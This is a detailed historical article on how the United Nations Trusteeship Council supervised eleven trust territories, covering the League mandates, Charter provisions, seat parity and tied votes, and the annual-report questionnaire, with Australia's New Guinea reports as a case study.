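# How the United Nations Trusteeship Council Supervised Trust Territories

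## How League mandates became eleven UN trust territories

From 1947 to 1994 the Trusteeship Council, one of the principal organs of the United Nations, supervised the governments that ran eleven trust territories in Africa and the Pacific. Ten were former German colonies and one was a former Italian colony. A state, called the administering authority, governed each territory on behalf of its inhabitants under an agreement with the United Nations, and had a duty to lead it towards self-government or independence. The administering authority made the laws and ran the courts, while the Council, which met in New York, read its reports, examined complaints from the inhabitants, sent missions to the territories and recommended changes. The last territory, the Pacific island group of Palau, left the system in 1994. The Council still exists, but it suspended its operations on 1 November of that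 year, according to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*.

### The League's mandates

At the end of the First World War, Allied armies held Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Several Allied governments wanted to annex what they had taken, but Allied leaders had spoken publicly of a peace without annexations. They settled on mandates, under which a state would govern a territory in the name of the League of Nations, the international organisation founded in 1920, and answer to the League for its conduct. The South African general Jan Smuts sketched the scheme in December 1918, for eastern Europe and the Near East only. He called the people of the German colonies barbarians who could not possibly govern themselves, but the American president, Woodrow Wilson, extended the scheme to them, as the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945) recounts.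 The Allied powers, not the League, chose the governing states, known as mandatories. The historian Susan Pedersen, in the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), counts fourteen mandates and seven mandatories. The mandates fell into three classes, which the encyclopedia article *The Trusteeship Council* distinguishes by their prospects. Class A, in the Middle East, could expect independence fairly soon. Class B, in tropical Africa, had only a distant prospect of independence. For Class C, South West Africa and the Pacific islands, the League's founders foresaw virtually no self-government.

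The League supervised through its Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of ten people (nine before 1927) who sat as individuals. The League Council, the organisation's executive body, picked them for personal competence, took the majority from states without mandates, and barred anyone whose post made them directly dependent on a government. Once or twice a year in Geneva they went through each mandatory's annual report with a representative of that government. They then advised the League Council, since they had no power to address recommendations directly to a mandatory. Inhabitants could petition the Commission, but only through the very government they were complaining about, which forwarded the petition with its own comments. When the Commission asked whether it might hear petitioners in person, the mandatories all objected, and the League Council sided with them. Nor did the Commission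 make visits. In 1925, after a petition from the Palestine Arab Congress, its Spanish member proposed going to Palestine. The British member replied that no mandatory could accept an inquiry in which it appeared as the defendant, and the Commission put the question off and never settled it. (The League Council did send special commissions to a few mandates, mostly over disputed frontiers.)

### What the Charter changed

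In 1945 the drafters of the United Nations Charter kept the League's basic arrangement of one state governing under international supervision. They gave it more ambitious aims. Article 76, in *Chapter XII*, of the United Nations Charter, contains four:

- international peace and security;
- the political, economic, social and educational advancement of the inhabitants, and "their progressive development towards self-government or independence";
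- respect for human rights, without distinction as to race, sex, language or religion;
- equal treatment for all UN members and their nationals in social, economic and commercial matters, and for the nationals in the courts.

The second goal was the real break from the League system. *The Trusteeship Council* points out that the League's founding treaty had not required mandatories to prepare anyone for self-determination. But the Charter's drafters did not choose between self-government and independence or set a date, and they tied progress to each territory's circumstances, the freely expressed wishes of its peoples and the terms of its agreement. A government could accept the goal without reservation and still argue, year after year, that its own territory was not ready.

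No territory entered the system automatically. Article 77 made three kinds eligible: existing mandates, territories detached from enemy states as a result of the Second World War, and colonies that their rulers chose to hand over, though no state ever volunteered one. For each territory, the "states directly concerned", including the mandatory power where there was one, had to agree on the text of a trusteeship agreement, which named the administering authority and set the terms. The United Nations then had to approve it. In practice, a mandatory power could therefore keep its territory out of the system, as South Africa did with South West Africa. Article 81 also allowed the United Nations itself to serve as an administering authority, but none of the eleven agreements used this option. The provision was what remained of a Chinese plan, which the United States at first supported, for the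 organisation to run all the trust territories directly.

The agreement for Western Samoa, in the United Nations' *Text of Agreements for Trust Territories* (1947), illustrates what an administering government took on. New Zealand received "full powers of administration, legislation and jurisdiction", subject to the agreement and the Charter, and could build military bases. In return it undertook to give Samoans a growing share in the administration and the legislature, and to guarantee freedom of speech, of the press, of assembly and of petition, subject to public order. It had to prohibit slavery, and also forced labour except for essential public works in an emergency. No Samoan land could change hands without the consent of the competent public authority, but because New Zealand held full powers in the territory, it largely administered this check itself. It also promised to apply whatever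 international conventions it considered suited to the territory. Much of the agreement similarly imposed firm duties but made the administering authority the first judge of what they required.

Four UN bodies shared the work of supervision:

- The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, held the United Nations' functions for ordinary trust territories under Article 85. It approved the agreements and any changes to them, by a two-thirds majority.
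- The Fourth Committee, an Assembly committee open to all members, debated the Trusteeship Council's report each year and could hear petitioners itself.
- The Trusteeship Council, under the Assembly's authority, did the detailed work. Its members were governments and not independent experts, and administering authorities held half of the seats.
- The Security Council took the Assembly's place for any zone that an agreement designated as a strategic area, which happened only with the Pacific Islands under the United States.

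Under the League, ten people chosen for their competence had advised a council of states. The UN's arrangement was more awkward, because the Trusteeship Council was itself made up of states, and half of them were under its supervision. It reported to the General Assembly, where the administering authorities were heavily outnumbered.

### The eleven territories

The General Assembly approved the first eight agreements on 13 December 1946. The Council could not be formed until then because half its seats were for administering authorities, and its work began only in 1947. Two more territories were added that year. The Security Council approved the *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947), which covered the Pacific Islands, on 2 April, and it entered into force on 18 July. The General Assembly approved the agreement for Nauru on 1 November. Somaliland, which Italy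 had lost in the war, became the eleventh trust territory in 1950, when Italy returned as its administering authority.

The table gives the year the United Nations approved each agreement. The endings and successor states come from the UN's *List of former Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories* and *Trust Territories that have achieved self-determination*. The approximate populations come from *A Voice From Africa* (1953), a UN public-information pamphlet.

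| Trust territory | Administering authority | Population, about 1953 | Placed under trusteeship | Ended | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togoland (British) | United Kingdom | 410,000 | 1946 | 1957 | Ghana, in union with the Gold Coast |
| Cameroons (French) | France | 3.1 million | 1946 | 1960 | Cameroon |
| Togoland (French) | France | 1.0 million | 1946 | 1960 | Togo |
| Somaliland | Italy | 1.2 million | 1950 | 1960 | Somalia, in union with British Somaliland |
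| Cameroons (British) | United Kingdom | 1.4 million | 1946 | 1961 | North to Nigeria, south to Cameroon |
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | 7.9 million | 1946 | 1961 | Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 4.1 million | 1946 | 1962 | Rwanda and Burundi |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | 85,000 | 1946 | 1962 | Western Samoa, now Samoa |
| Nauru | Australia, also on behalf of New Zealand and the United Kingdom | 3,200 | 1947 | 1968 | Nauru |
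| New Guinea | Australia | 1.1 million | 1946 | 1975 | Papua New Guinea, in union with Papua |
| Pacific Islands | United States | 57,000 | 1947 | 1990 and 1994 | Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and the Northern Marianas (1990); Palau (1994) |

The table includes ten of the fourteen mandates: all six in Class B and every Class C territory except South West Africa. It includes no Class A mandates. Iraq had been independent since 1932, Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan were independent by 1946, and Palestine remained a British mandate until 1948. The Council therefore dealt mainly with the peoples whom the League's founders had considered furthest from governing themselves. Eight of the eleven trusteeships had ended by 1962, but the dates alone are poor evidence that trusteeship sped up independence, because Nigeria and the Belgian Congo, which bordered trust territories but were outside the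 system, became independent in 1960.

### Trust territories and ordinary colonies

Trust territories were legally distinct from neighbouring colonies, though the same powers governed both, often through the same officials. Britain ran its parts of Togoland and the Cameroons as portions of the Gold Coast and Nigeria, Belgium joined Ruanda-Urundi administratively to the Congo, and Australia did the same with New Guinea and Papua. A colonial power governed a colony by right of possession or protection, but an administering authority never had sovereignty over its trust territory and governed there only on the terms it had agreed with the United Nations.

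For ordinary colonies, which UN documents call non-self-governing territories, the Charter contains only a declaration. In Article 73, part of Chapter XI, colonial powers accept "as a sacred trust" the obligation to promote the well-being of the inhabitants and to develop self-government. Their one concrete duty to the United Nations, set out in paragraph (e), was to send the Secretary-General statistics and other technical information on economic, social and educational conditions, "for information purposes" and subject to security and constitutional limits. Paragraph (e) does not mention political conditions. The Charter gave the United Nations no right to receive petitions from a colony or to inspect it, and there was no agreement by which to judge the colonial power's conduct.

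In 1953, the United Nations counted 59 territories under the lighter regime, with some 150 million inhabitants, compared with about 20 million in the trust territories.

### What the Council could and could not do

The Council's powers come from Article 87 of the United Nations Charter, in Chapter XIII, which grants them to the General Assembly and, under its authority, to the Council.

- **Reports.** It could consider the reports of the administering authority, which had to report every year on the basis of a questionnaire that the Council drew up.
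- **Petitions.** It could accept petitions, meaning requests or complaints about a trust territory, and examine them in consultation with the administering authority.
- **Visits.** It could send periodic missions to the territories, at times agreed with the administering authority.
- **Other actions.** It could take "these and other actions" so long as they conformed to the trusteeship agreements.

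The powers to accept petitions and make visits were a considerable advance on the League's procedure. Inhabitants could now write directly to the United Nations, and by the end of 1953 twenty Africans from five territories had also appeared in person before the Council or the Assembly. Visits, which the British member had thought no mandatory power could accept, now took place every year and reached each territory about once every three years. But the administering authority had a part in all three procedures, since it wrote the reports, gave its views on petitions and had to agree to the timing of visits.

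The Council could only make recommendations based on this information. It could not repeal a law in a trust territory or order a new one, fine a government that ignored it, or replace an administering authority. The United Nations also could not tighten a territory's trusteeship terms on its own, because Article 79 required the states directly concerned to agree to any amendment. The Samoan agreement allowed the International Court of Justice to give a binding judgment, but only in a dispute between New Zealand and another UN member, so neither the Council nor a Samoan could bring a case under that clause.

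The United Nations acknowledged in its pamphlet that its role was "to supervise, not to govern" and equated its power with that of public opinion. It also conceded that the effect of trusteeship on the territories "defies any exact judgment". These admissions deserve some weight because they came from a department whose job was to publicise the organisation.

In 1947 it was unclear whether public opinion would be enough, and the League's record was mixed. Pedersen, who studied all three classes of mandate, told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that as a rule they were not governed differently or better than colonies. In her view, the system did make an imperial government's conduct a matter for international argument. Petitions rarely won redress, according to the Times Higher Education review of her book *The Guardians*, but they generated publicity and gave opponents of imperial rule a new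 place to confront it. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's account of the book, Britain found the scrutiny over Iraq so burdensome that it preferred to declare the country fit for statehood in 1932 and settle for military and economic dominance over a client state.

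## Equal seats for administering and other states

Because the Council could only recommend, its weight depended on what a majority of its members would agree to say about governments that sat among them. Article 86 of the Charter settled who the members were:

- every UN member that administered a trust territory;
- any permanent member of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom or the United States) that did not administer one;
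- enough other UN members, whom the General Assembly elected for three-year terms, to divide the Council equally between administering and non-administering states.

Delegates and lawyers called this equal division "parity." It fixed the ratio of administering to other states but not the size of the Council. A United Nations Secretariat memorandum, *Conditions Necessary for the Constitution of the Trusteeship Council* (1946), pointed out that the Assembly had to elect members only if the first two groups were not already equal in number.

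The permanent members secured their guaranteed seats at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drafted the Charter. The Soviet Union had objected to a proposal by the United States, France and China that could have left a permanent member off the Trusteeship Council. According to the law-journal article *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1969), a Canadian delegate attributed the guarantee to these states' "world-wide interests". China and the Soviet Union never governed a trust territory, so they always counted as non-administering members. The guarantee allowed parity while many states administered trust territories, but later made it impossible.

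### Counting the seats

At the start of 1947 the Council had five administering and five non-administering members. In July the United States ratified its agreement for the Pacific Islands and became an administering member, which made the split six to four. The Assembly then had to elect two more non-administering members to bring each group to six. According to a New Zealand government report, *Trusteeship Council*, this took ten ballots because each winner needed a two-thirds majority. The Philippines won a seat on the eighth ballot and Costa Rica on the tenth, after Norway withdrew.

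Article 86 reserves Council seats for UN members, and Italy, the administering authority for Somaliland, did not yet belong to the United Nations. The United Nations' *Question of the full participation of Italy* records the Byelorussian delegate's argument in the Fourth Committee that, for that reason, the committee had no competence even to discuss Italy's participation. The Council let Italy sit without a vote from February 1951, according to *U.N. Trusteeship Council* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Italy became a full member only after it joined the United Nations in December 1955, and the Council grew to seven administering and seven other members.

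| Date | Administering states | Permanent members without a trust territory | Elected members | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1947 | Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, United Kingdom | China, Soviet Union, United States | Iraq, Mexico | 5–5 |
| Late 1947 | The same five and the United States | China, Soviet Union | Costa Rica, Iraq, Mexico, Philippines | 6–6 |
| 1959 | The same six and Italy | China, Soviet Union | Burma, Haiti, India, Paraguay, United Arab Republic | 7–7 |
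| July 1960 | Australia, Belgium, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, Soviet Union | Bolivia, Burma, India, Paraguay, United Arab Republic | 5–8 |
| February 1968 | Australia, United States | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Liberia | 2–5 |

In *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council*, Bailey (1959) anticipated that the numbers of administering and non-administering members would become unequal in 1960. France's two trust territories became independent that year, but France kept its seat as a permanent member and joined the non-administering group. Italy left the Council on 1 July, while the five elected members still had terms to serve. The gap could close as those terms ended, and by January 1968 the Council again had equal numbers, with four members in each group.

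After Nauru's trusteeship ended on 31 January 1968, the Council could no longer have equal numbers of administering and non-administering states. New Zealand, which had no other trust territory, lost its seat. The United Kingdom kept its seat as a permanent member of the Security Council but now counted as a non-administering state. This left two administering states and five non-administering ones, made up of four permanent members and Liberia, whose term ran to the end of the year. Liberia's departure reduced the second group only to four. The General Assembly could not restore the balance because it could elect only non-administering members and could not remove a permanent member.

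Parity was therefore possible only while there were at least as many administering states as permanent members without a trust territory. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* cites a 1957 calculation by James Murray, who had written a book on the trusteeship system, that parity required at least three administering states. Three were enough only if two of them were permanent members, which left three permanent members without a trust territory. In 1968 there were two administering states, and only one of them, the United States, was a permanent member.

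### Was a Council without parity lawful?

The legal argument began in the General Assembly in 1959, before the numbers became unequal. It was about whether equality was a condition of the Council's existence or only an instruction to the Assembly about how many members to elect.

Several governments considered parity a legal requirement. In 1959 Pakistan's delegate said that without it "it is not a Trusteeship Council, but something else", and the Soviet delegate warned that the Council's membership would no longer accord with the Charter once France left Togoland. Mongi Slim of Tunisia told the Assembly in 1961 that the Council was in an illegal position, which could impair the validity of its decisions.

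In a 1956 study of the system, Charmian Toussaint read the clause more narrowly. In her view, the equality requirement mattered only when the Assembly was deciding whether to elect additional members, and its purpose was to restore the balance when administering powers were in the majority, not when they were in the minority. The lawyer Theodor Meron reached a similar conclusion in 1960 from the Council's practice, in which nobody had treated a temporary lack of parity as making the Council illegal.

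Meron's precedents are of little help with 1968 because they concern gaps that an election or an expiring term could close. Toussaint's reading does cover the 1968 situation. The strict reading would also mean, oddly, that the Council could no longer lawfully exist because most trusteeships had ended successfully, which would have left the inhabitants of New Guinea and the Pacific Islands without a supervisor.

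By November 1967 the Soviet Union had changed its position. Its delegate said that the clause existed to stop administering powers from outnumbering the others, and that this was no longer a danger. He also opposed amending the Charter, a possibility the Secretary-General had raised. An amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so Soviet opposition was a serious obstacle, although *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* argues that adoption by the Assembly alone would have put moral pressure on reluctant powers.

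There was also an argument that parity had failed six years earlier without anyone noticing. Australia governed Nauru on behalf of itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and India's delegate suggested in 1959 that only Australia should count as administering it. If so, New Zealand should have left the Council when Western Samoa's trusteeship ended, and the United Kingdom should have become a non-administering member when Tanganyika's ended.

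The Council continued its work without an amendment to Article 86. From 1975, when New Guinea's trusteeship ended, the United States was the only administering member, and the other four permanent members of the Security Council were the non-administering members.

### One vote each, and what happened in a tie

Under Article 89 of the UN Charter, each member had one vote, and decisions required a majority of the members present and voting. All five permanent members of the Security Council sat on the Trusteeship Council, but they had no veto there. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956) specify that members who abstained did not count as voting and that two-thirds of the members made a quorum.

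Equal seats gave the two groups equal votes only when every member attended. In April 1947, the Soviet seat was empty while the Council debated its rules. Mexico's delegate, Luis Padilla Nervo, pointed out that a single absence left the administering powers permanently in the majority. He also worried that, with enough abstentions, two votes could decide a matter for the whole Council. He suggested requiring either a majority of all members or two-thirds of them for important decisions. The Belgian delegate replied that Article 89 ruled out a two-thirds requirement, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh Meeting* (1947).

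Under Rule 38, if a vote split equally, the Council voted again at its next meeting or after a short recess. The United States had asked for the recess option because, on the last day of a session, the next meeting might be six months away. The proposal failed unless the second vote produced a majority in favour. The president had no casting vote.

Ties were common. The United Nations' *Article 89*, part of an official digest of the organisation's practice, counts 49 proposals that failed after two successive ties in the four regular sessions of 1955 and 1956 (15, 17, 7 and 10 by session). The second vote broke the tie in only three other cases, with two proposals passing and one failing. This suggests that most ties reflected settled positions rather than momentary confusion.

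Most of the 49 proposals were parts of draft resolutions on petitions or of recommendations about conditions in a territory. Eight were about whether to examine particular documents individually as petitions, seven were about General Assembly requests to the Council, and three were about requests to address the Council in person.

In the summer of 1955, a petitioner from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to grant a hearing. The Council had twelve voting members, six administering states and six others, and France, which governed the territory, was entitled to one of the votes. The United Nations' *Article 87* records that the vote tied six to six, so the refusal stood. It gives only the totals, so it is unclear whether the vote divided the administering states from the others. With all twelve members voting, a petitioner needed seven votes to get a hearing,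 so any six members could block one.

The rules did little about this conflict of interest. Rule 52 allowed a president to hand the chair to the vice-president for business directly connected with his own country, such as a report or petition on a territory it governed. The United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1960) lists Girolamo Vitelli of Italy as president and U Tin Maung of Burma as vice-president in the spring of 1960, so Vitelli could have stepped aside when the Council discussed Somaliland, which Italy administered. But the president decided whether to step aside, and the rule applied only to the chair, so an administering authority could still vote on its own territory.

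### Experts, governments and the Fourth Committee

The League's safeguard was a panel of individual experts, while the Trusteeship Council's was an equal balance between administering and other governments. Under Article 86, each Council member sends one "specially qualified" person, but that person represents the state. The Council did not try to make these representatives independent of their governments. It kept the same balance in its smaller bodies, including the committee on petitions, with three members from each group, and the visiting missions, with two from each.

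The Fourth Committee was open to all UN members, so it did not have equal numbers of administering and other states. For most of 1955, only six of the sixty UN members administered trust territories. The committee could draft resolutions that the Council would never have passed, and the Assembly could adopt them over the administering states' objections. But carrying out an Assembly request usually required another vote in the Council, where half of the members could block it. The Council's seven tied votes on Assembly recommendations in 1955 and 1956 arose this way.

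The Council's responses to the Assembly varied. When the Assembly asked for a separate section on progress towards self-government in each Council report, the Council told its drafting committees to provide the material. When the Assembly recommended ways for the inhabitants to take part in the Council's work, the Council took note but adopted no specific procedure, according to the United Nations' *Article 86*. More inhabitants came to New York, but many were members of the administering authorities' delegations. New Zealand brought three Samoans to one session, and Italy brought the Somali minister of economic affairs to another.

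A third request from the Assembly, for a special mission to study the future of the two Togolands, ended in a compromise. France, one of the governments under supervision, answered that the Charter allowed only periodic visits, but offered to accept the study as part of the regular mission due in 1955. The sponsors rewrote their draft on those terms, and it passed by eleven votes to none with one abstention.

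### Arguments for and against parity

Bailey considered parity one of the reasons for the system's success. Neither side could force through a text that the other found unacceptable. In a passage that *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes, he wrote that this induced "an attitude of moderation, a search for the acceptable compromise". He thought parity had also kept the Council's approach technical rather than political. His argument is stronger because the Council depended on the administering authorities for information and for action. If they had always been outvoted, the Council could have passed stronger resolutions, but it would have had no better means of getting them carried out.

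The tie record is compatible with this. In most of the 49 cases, the failed proposal was part of a text that the Council adopted or an alternative to one, so the Council's work continued. But the record is equally compatible with dilution, in which the Council passed what remained after half its members had struck out the uncomfortable parts. Moderate wording is evidence of agreement in New York, but it is weak evidence of conduct in the territories.

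The main objection to parity is that it let the governing states judge themselves. They had half the votes, and a tie left things as they were. This favoured them, because critics needed a majority to change policy, while a government that wanted to carry on as before usually needed nothing from the Council.

With half the votes, the administering states could block criticism but could not pass a resolution of approval on their own. The rule on tied votes also worked against an administering state when it wanted something from the Council. Some of the ties in 1955 and 1956 were on a French draft resolution about the future of French Togoland. Nor did the non-administering states always vote together. When an organisation in British Togoland asked for an outside lawyer to represent it, the Council refused by seven votes to four. Only six administering states had a vote at the time, so at least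 one non-administering state must have voted to refuse.

Members who lost a vote could also take their case to the General Assembly. Rule 64 let any member attach a minority statement to a report. In 1956, after three rival texts on one territory's progress towards self-government had all failed, the Council voted by seven to six, with one abstention, to print them in its report to the Assembly, where members of the Fourth Committee could read them. This is probably the best answer to the charge that administering states judged themselves, though it relies on the Assembly and not on the equal division of seats.

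After 1960, administering states were usually outnumbered on the Council. This period is a poor test of whether equal seats had restrained the Council, because by mid-1962 it supervised only Nauru, New Guinea and the Pacific Islands.

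## The questionnaire and the annual report

The Council's main account of conditions in a trust territory was the annual report from the government administering it. Article 88 of the Charter required the administering authority of an ordinary trust territory to submit this report to the General Assembly. The report had to follow the Council's questionnaire on the political, economic, social and educational advancement of the inhabitants, so the administering authority could not choose the subjects alone.

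### What a government had to disclose

In April 1947 the Council asked Australia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States to write the questionnaire. They worked from British, French, American and UN Secretariat drafts and from the League's old questionnaire. They met eleven times in under a fortnight, and the Council approved the result on 25 April. All but Mexico were administering authorities or were about to become administering authorities, so the states that would have to answer the questions played a large part in writing them.

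It was not a gentle document, all the same. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Provisional Questionnaire* (1947) has 247 numbered items, many of them containing several questions, and an appendix with 13 groups of statistical tables. Among other things, the Council wanted to know:

- **Public order:** whether the government had used police or troops against collective violence, what had caused the violence, and what the government had done about the causes.
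- **Self-government:** what laws or other steps during the year had moved the territory towards self-government or independence.
- **Taxation:** whether people who could not pay their taxes had to work instead, how officials calculated the equivalent, and how many people had paid in this way.
- **Land:** how much land the indigenous inhabitants, the government and outsiders each held, and what share of the outsiders' land was in productive use.
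- **Labour:** whether the law allowed compulsory labour for essential public works, for how long and on what terms.
- **Petitions:** what guarantees protected the right to petition.
- **Punishment:** whether courts could order corporal punishment, forced residence or deportation, and whether these penalties applied to everyone or only to the indigenous inhabitants. One table called for the cubic feet of space each prisoner had at night.

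The government also had to give its own assessment of the year's progress and describe the state of public opinion.

Some of these questions matched promises in the trusteeship agreements. New Zealand, for example, had promised to restrict compulsory labour in Western Samoa, and an honest answer on the subject would let the Council check whether it was keeping that promise. Other questions were easier to evade. A government could simply answer yes when asked whether "all elements of the population" were secure in their human rights.

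### The revisions of 1952 and 1961

The Council called its questionnaire provisional and planned to revise it in November 1947. It completed the revision on 6 June 1952. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Revision of the Provisional Questionnaire* explains part of the delay. The Council appointed a drafting committee in July 1950, but the committee did not meet until seven months later. In May 1951 it had to stop again because the French translation of its papers was late and Belgium and France had not prepared their comments.

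The committee also disagreed about what an annual report should be. The British member, supported by Belgium, wanted to let governments write a continuous narrative, with an index showing where they had covered each question. He saw no need to repeat facts that did not change from year to year, and he wanted no further revision for at least five years. The Dominican member replied that the Council could not shorten the questionnaire or require less information. The committee rejected Australia's proposed cuts, which would have removed much of that information. It did agree that, for the time being, governments could supply whatever statistics they had.

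The new questionnaire separated law from practice more clearly. Governments had to explain how far officials and councils worked together "both in law and in practice", and to give examples of how legislatures had used their powers. They also had to set out their policy for bringing the territory to self-government or independence, and the main remaining obstacles. This was more searching than the 1947 request for a list of the year's steps, though governments did not have to give a date.

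The Council amended the questionnaire on 7 July 1961, by which time four of the eleven trusteeships had ended. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Questionnaire* (1961) has 190 numbered questions, 23 statistical annexes and a further annex for treaties. The earlier version had 247 questions, but the revisers grouped related questions under one number, so the lower count does not mean that governments had less to disclose. The single question on law-making bodies, for example, has seven parts and requires the name and sex of every current member and the method of selection.

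Article 88 refers to the inhabitants of "each trust territory", and the Dominican member had argued that the Council should adapt its questions to particular territories where necessary. In 1953 the General Assembly gave this task to El Salvador, Haiti, India and Syria, none of which administered a trust territory. According to the United Nations' *Article 88*, another part of its digest of practice, the four decided to leave out six territories whose trusteeship might soon end. The Council postponed their proposals for New Guinea by one session so that Australia could comment. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Special questionnaire for the Trust Territory of New Guinea* (1959) is five pages long and supplements the general questionnaire.

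### New Guinea's report for 1947–48

Australia's report on New Guinea for the year to 30 June 1948 reached the Secretary-General on 9 February 1949. This was almost six weeks past the six-month limit in a later version of the Trusteeship Council's rules of procedure. Council members received the report on 4 March. The Council's *Examination of Annual Reports* (1949), written by its drafting committee on New Guinea, summarises the report and the debate that followed.

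Australia disclosed several unfavourable facts. It had passed no legislation that year to advance the territory towards self-government or independence. The courts had convicted 2,229 people, more than twice as many as the year before. Government schools taught 1,899 indigenous children in a territory of about a million people, although Australia estimated that mission schools had some 60,000 pupils. Education accounted for 52,256 pounds of about 1.66 million in total spending, or roughly 3 per cent.

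Members next sent in written questions, which the Secretariat sorted by subject and passed to Australia's special representative. J. R. Halligan, the head of the Australian government department responsible for external territories, filled this role. Australia also had an ordinary delegate on the Council, but the special representative was there to answer detailed questions about the territory. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the Annual Reports* (1949) contains Halligan's replies.

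The Philippine delegate pointed out that Australia had left out most of the additional information the Council had requested in 1948. Halligan answered that the request had come too late for the report, and supplied some of the missing figures. Indigenous inhabitants held 12,445 savings accounts, averaging 19 Australian pounds each. Thirty-nine people had died in accidents at work, 29 of them when a plane carrying mine workers crashed. The Council might have waited another year for these figures if a member had not compared the report with the earlier request.

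Other answers were less useful. Mexico asked how long it would be before all of New Guinea was under government control, and Halligan said he could not forecast it. When Mexico asked how many officials worked in New Guinea, not counting those in the neighbouring Australian colony of Papua, he could only estimate about 600.

A special representative normally opened the examination with a statement that brought the report up to date, and members then questioned him subject by subject. According to the United Nations meeting record, one such representative, Halligan, took his place at the Council table on 30 June 1949, exactly a year after the period under review had ended. Members questioned him over four meetings, and by 7 July they had also finished a general debate in which they gave their own views of the territory.

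The sharpest exchange concerned what Australia called peaceful penetration, its policy of sending patrols to bring new areas under control. In July 1947 a party had killed five members of the Dika tribe. The Philippine delegate approved of the policy but doubted that Australia was following it in practice. Australia's delegate replied that the party had not been carrying out the policy and would never have entered the area if it had obeyed orders.

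The administering states criticized one another as well as defending one another. France wanted the Council to repeat all its earlier recommendations and obtain an assurance that the next report would describe the results. The United States complained that Australia had supplied too few copies of its report in time for members to study it properly. But both the United States and the United Kingdom thought Australia's work deserved praise on the whole.

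**The drafting committee.** The Council then chose China, Mexico, New Zealand and the United States to write up its findings, which again gave the administering states half the places. Their draft of 18 July contained 25 conclusions and recommendations. They commended Australia for the "good work which, on the whole, it has carried out". They also recommended that it should, among other things:

- review how patrols applied the policy of peaceful penetration, and recruit more mature officers to lead them;
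- study the possibility of raising the minimum wage of 15 shillings a month;
- end the administrator's power to keep a person declared a habitual criminal in prison indefinitely, and leave such declarations to the courts;
- formally abolish corporal punishment, although Australia had reported that no court had ordered any since civil administration resumed.

Much of the draft came from the debate. The British delegate, for instance, had suggested giving village councils some financial responsibility and hiring older officials on contracts of five or ten years, and the draft includes both ideas. The committee could also weaken a delegate's demand. The Soviet delegate wanted Australia to set up legislative bodies for New Guinea that were independent of Papua, but the committee asked Australia only to "study the possibility" of a separate legislature.

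### Votes, the government's reply and the chapter for the Assembly

The Council's handling of a later New Guinea report, for the year to June 1952, illustrates the remaining steps. On 20 July 1953, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, members voted separately on 22 draft paragraphs and adopted all of them, usually with ten votes in favour out of twelve. Australia abstained on every one. Its delegate explained that this did not imply any specific objection, since most of the recommendations dealt with matters his government would have to consider.

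His one exception was a recommendation on public health, which called for Australia to submit "definitive plans", including for its hospitals. The delegate answered that, in Australia's consistent view, the trusteeship system did not require the Council to approve a government's plans for future action. He added that Australia would go on cooperating in all appropriate ways. His reply marked a limit to what the annual report could achieve, because Australia accepted that it had to account for what it had done but kept the decision on what to do next for itself.

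Members could also propose recommendations from the floor. Syria wanted Australia to seek help from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in choosing local languages for teaching. Belgium objected that the people who knew these languages best were already in New Guinea. The American delegate suggested asking Australia only to "consider the desirability of seeking" such help, and the softened text passed by nine votes to one. A similar Syrian proposal, on UN technical assistance for community projects, passed by seven votes to one with four abstentions.

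The Council then assembled its chapter on New Guinea for the General Assembly. It used a Secretariat working paper on conditions in the territory as the basic text and put its recommendations at the end of the relevant sections. Delegates had until six o'clock that evening to say which of their individual remarks they wanted included, so criticisms that had not won a majority could still reach the Assembly.

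### Following up earlier recommendations

From 1947, every administering authority had to say in its annual report what it had done about the Council's and the Assembly's recommendations. The answers varied a good deal in substance, as Halligan's replies in 1949 show.

In 1948 the Council had recommended that Australia review the powers of its proposed village councils to give the inhabitants more initiative in running their own affairs. Halligan cited an Australian law of March 1949 that provided for such councils, and an ordinance that officials had already drafted. He could not tell members what was in the ordinance, which disappointed the Philippine delegate. It is unclear how much credit the Council deserves, because some village councils had existed since 1936, mainly around the town of Rabaul, and Halligan presented the law as the result of that experience. Australia's delegate also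 remarked that his government had sometimes started work on measures before the Council recommended them.

In 1948 the Council had asked Australia to reconsider its plan to unite the administrations of New Guinea and Papua. Halligan replied that Australia had "fully considered" the Council's views and that the new law reflected its decisions. The law still united the two administrations. A government could give this kind of answer to almost any recommendation, whatever it had decided.

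In 1950 the General Assembly tried to make it harder for such answers to go unexamined. In resolution 433 (V), it asked the Council to record in its own reports how the administering authority had carried out each earlier recommendation, so that an Assembly delegate could look up a recommendation and see whether it had led to any action. Until then, this had mainly been the job of the administering government, which reported on its own compliance.

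This probably made inaction easier to see, but it gave the Council no new way to end it. For example, the drafting committee recommended in 1949 that corporal punishment be formally abolished in New Guinea, and the Assembly later passed two resolutions calling for its immediate abolition in all trust territories. In July 1953 the Council was still adopting a recommendation on the subject, and the Soviet delegate voted against it because he thought it fell short of what the Assembly had demanded.

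### Self-reporting and delay

The governing state wrote the annual report, so much of what the Council passed on to the Assembly was that government's own account. The drafting committee acknowledged this in 1949 by heading its description of New Guinea as conditions "stated" by the administering authority and its special representative. A gap in the report could mean that Australia lacked the information. It did not know how many people lived in New Guinea, for example, because it had never counted those outside the areas it controlled. Before the war it had estimated their number at about 300,000, compared with nearly 669,000 people in the controlled areas. The Soviet delegate was therefore too quick to treat gaps as evidence that Australia had done nothing on the missing subjects, though a Council member in New York could not easily tell whether a government lacked information or was withholding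 it. Petitions and the reports of visiting missions gave the Council some information from outside the government, which members could compare with the annual report.

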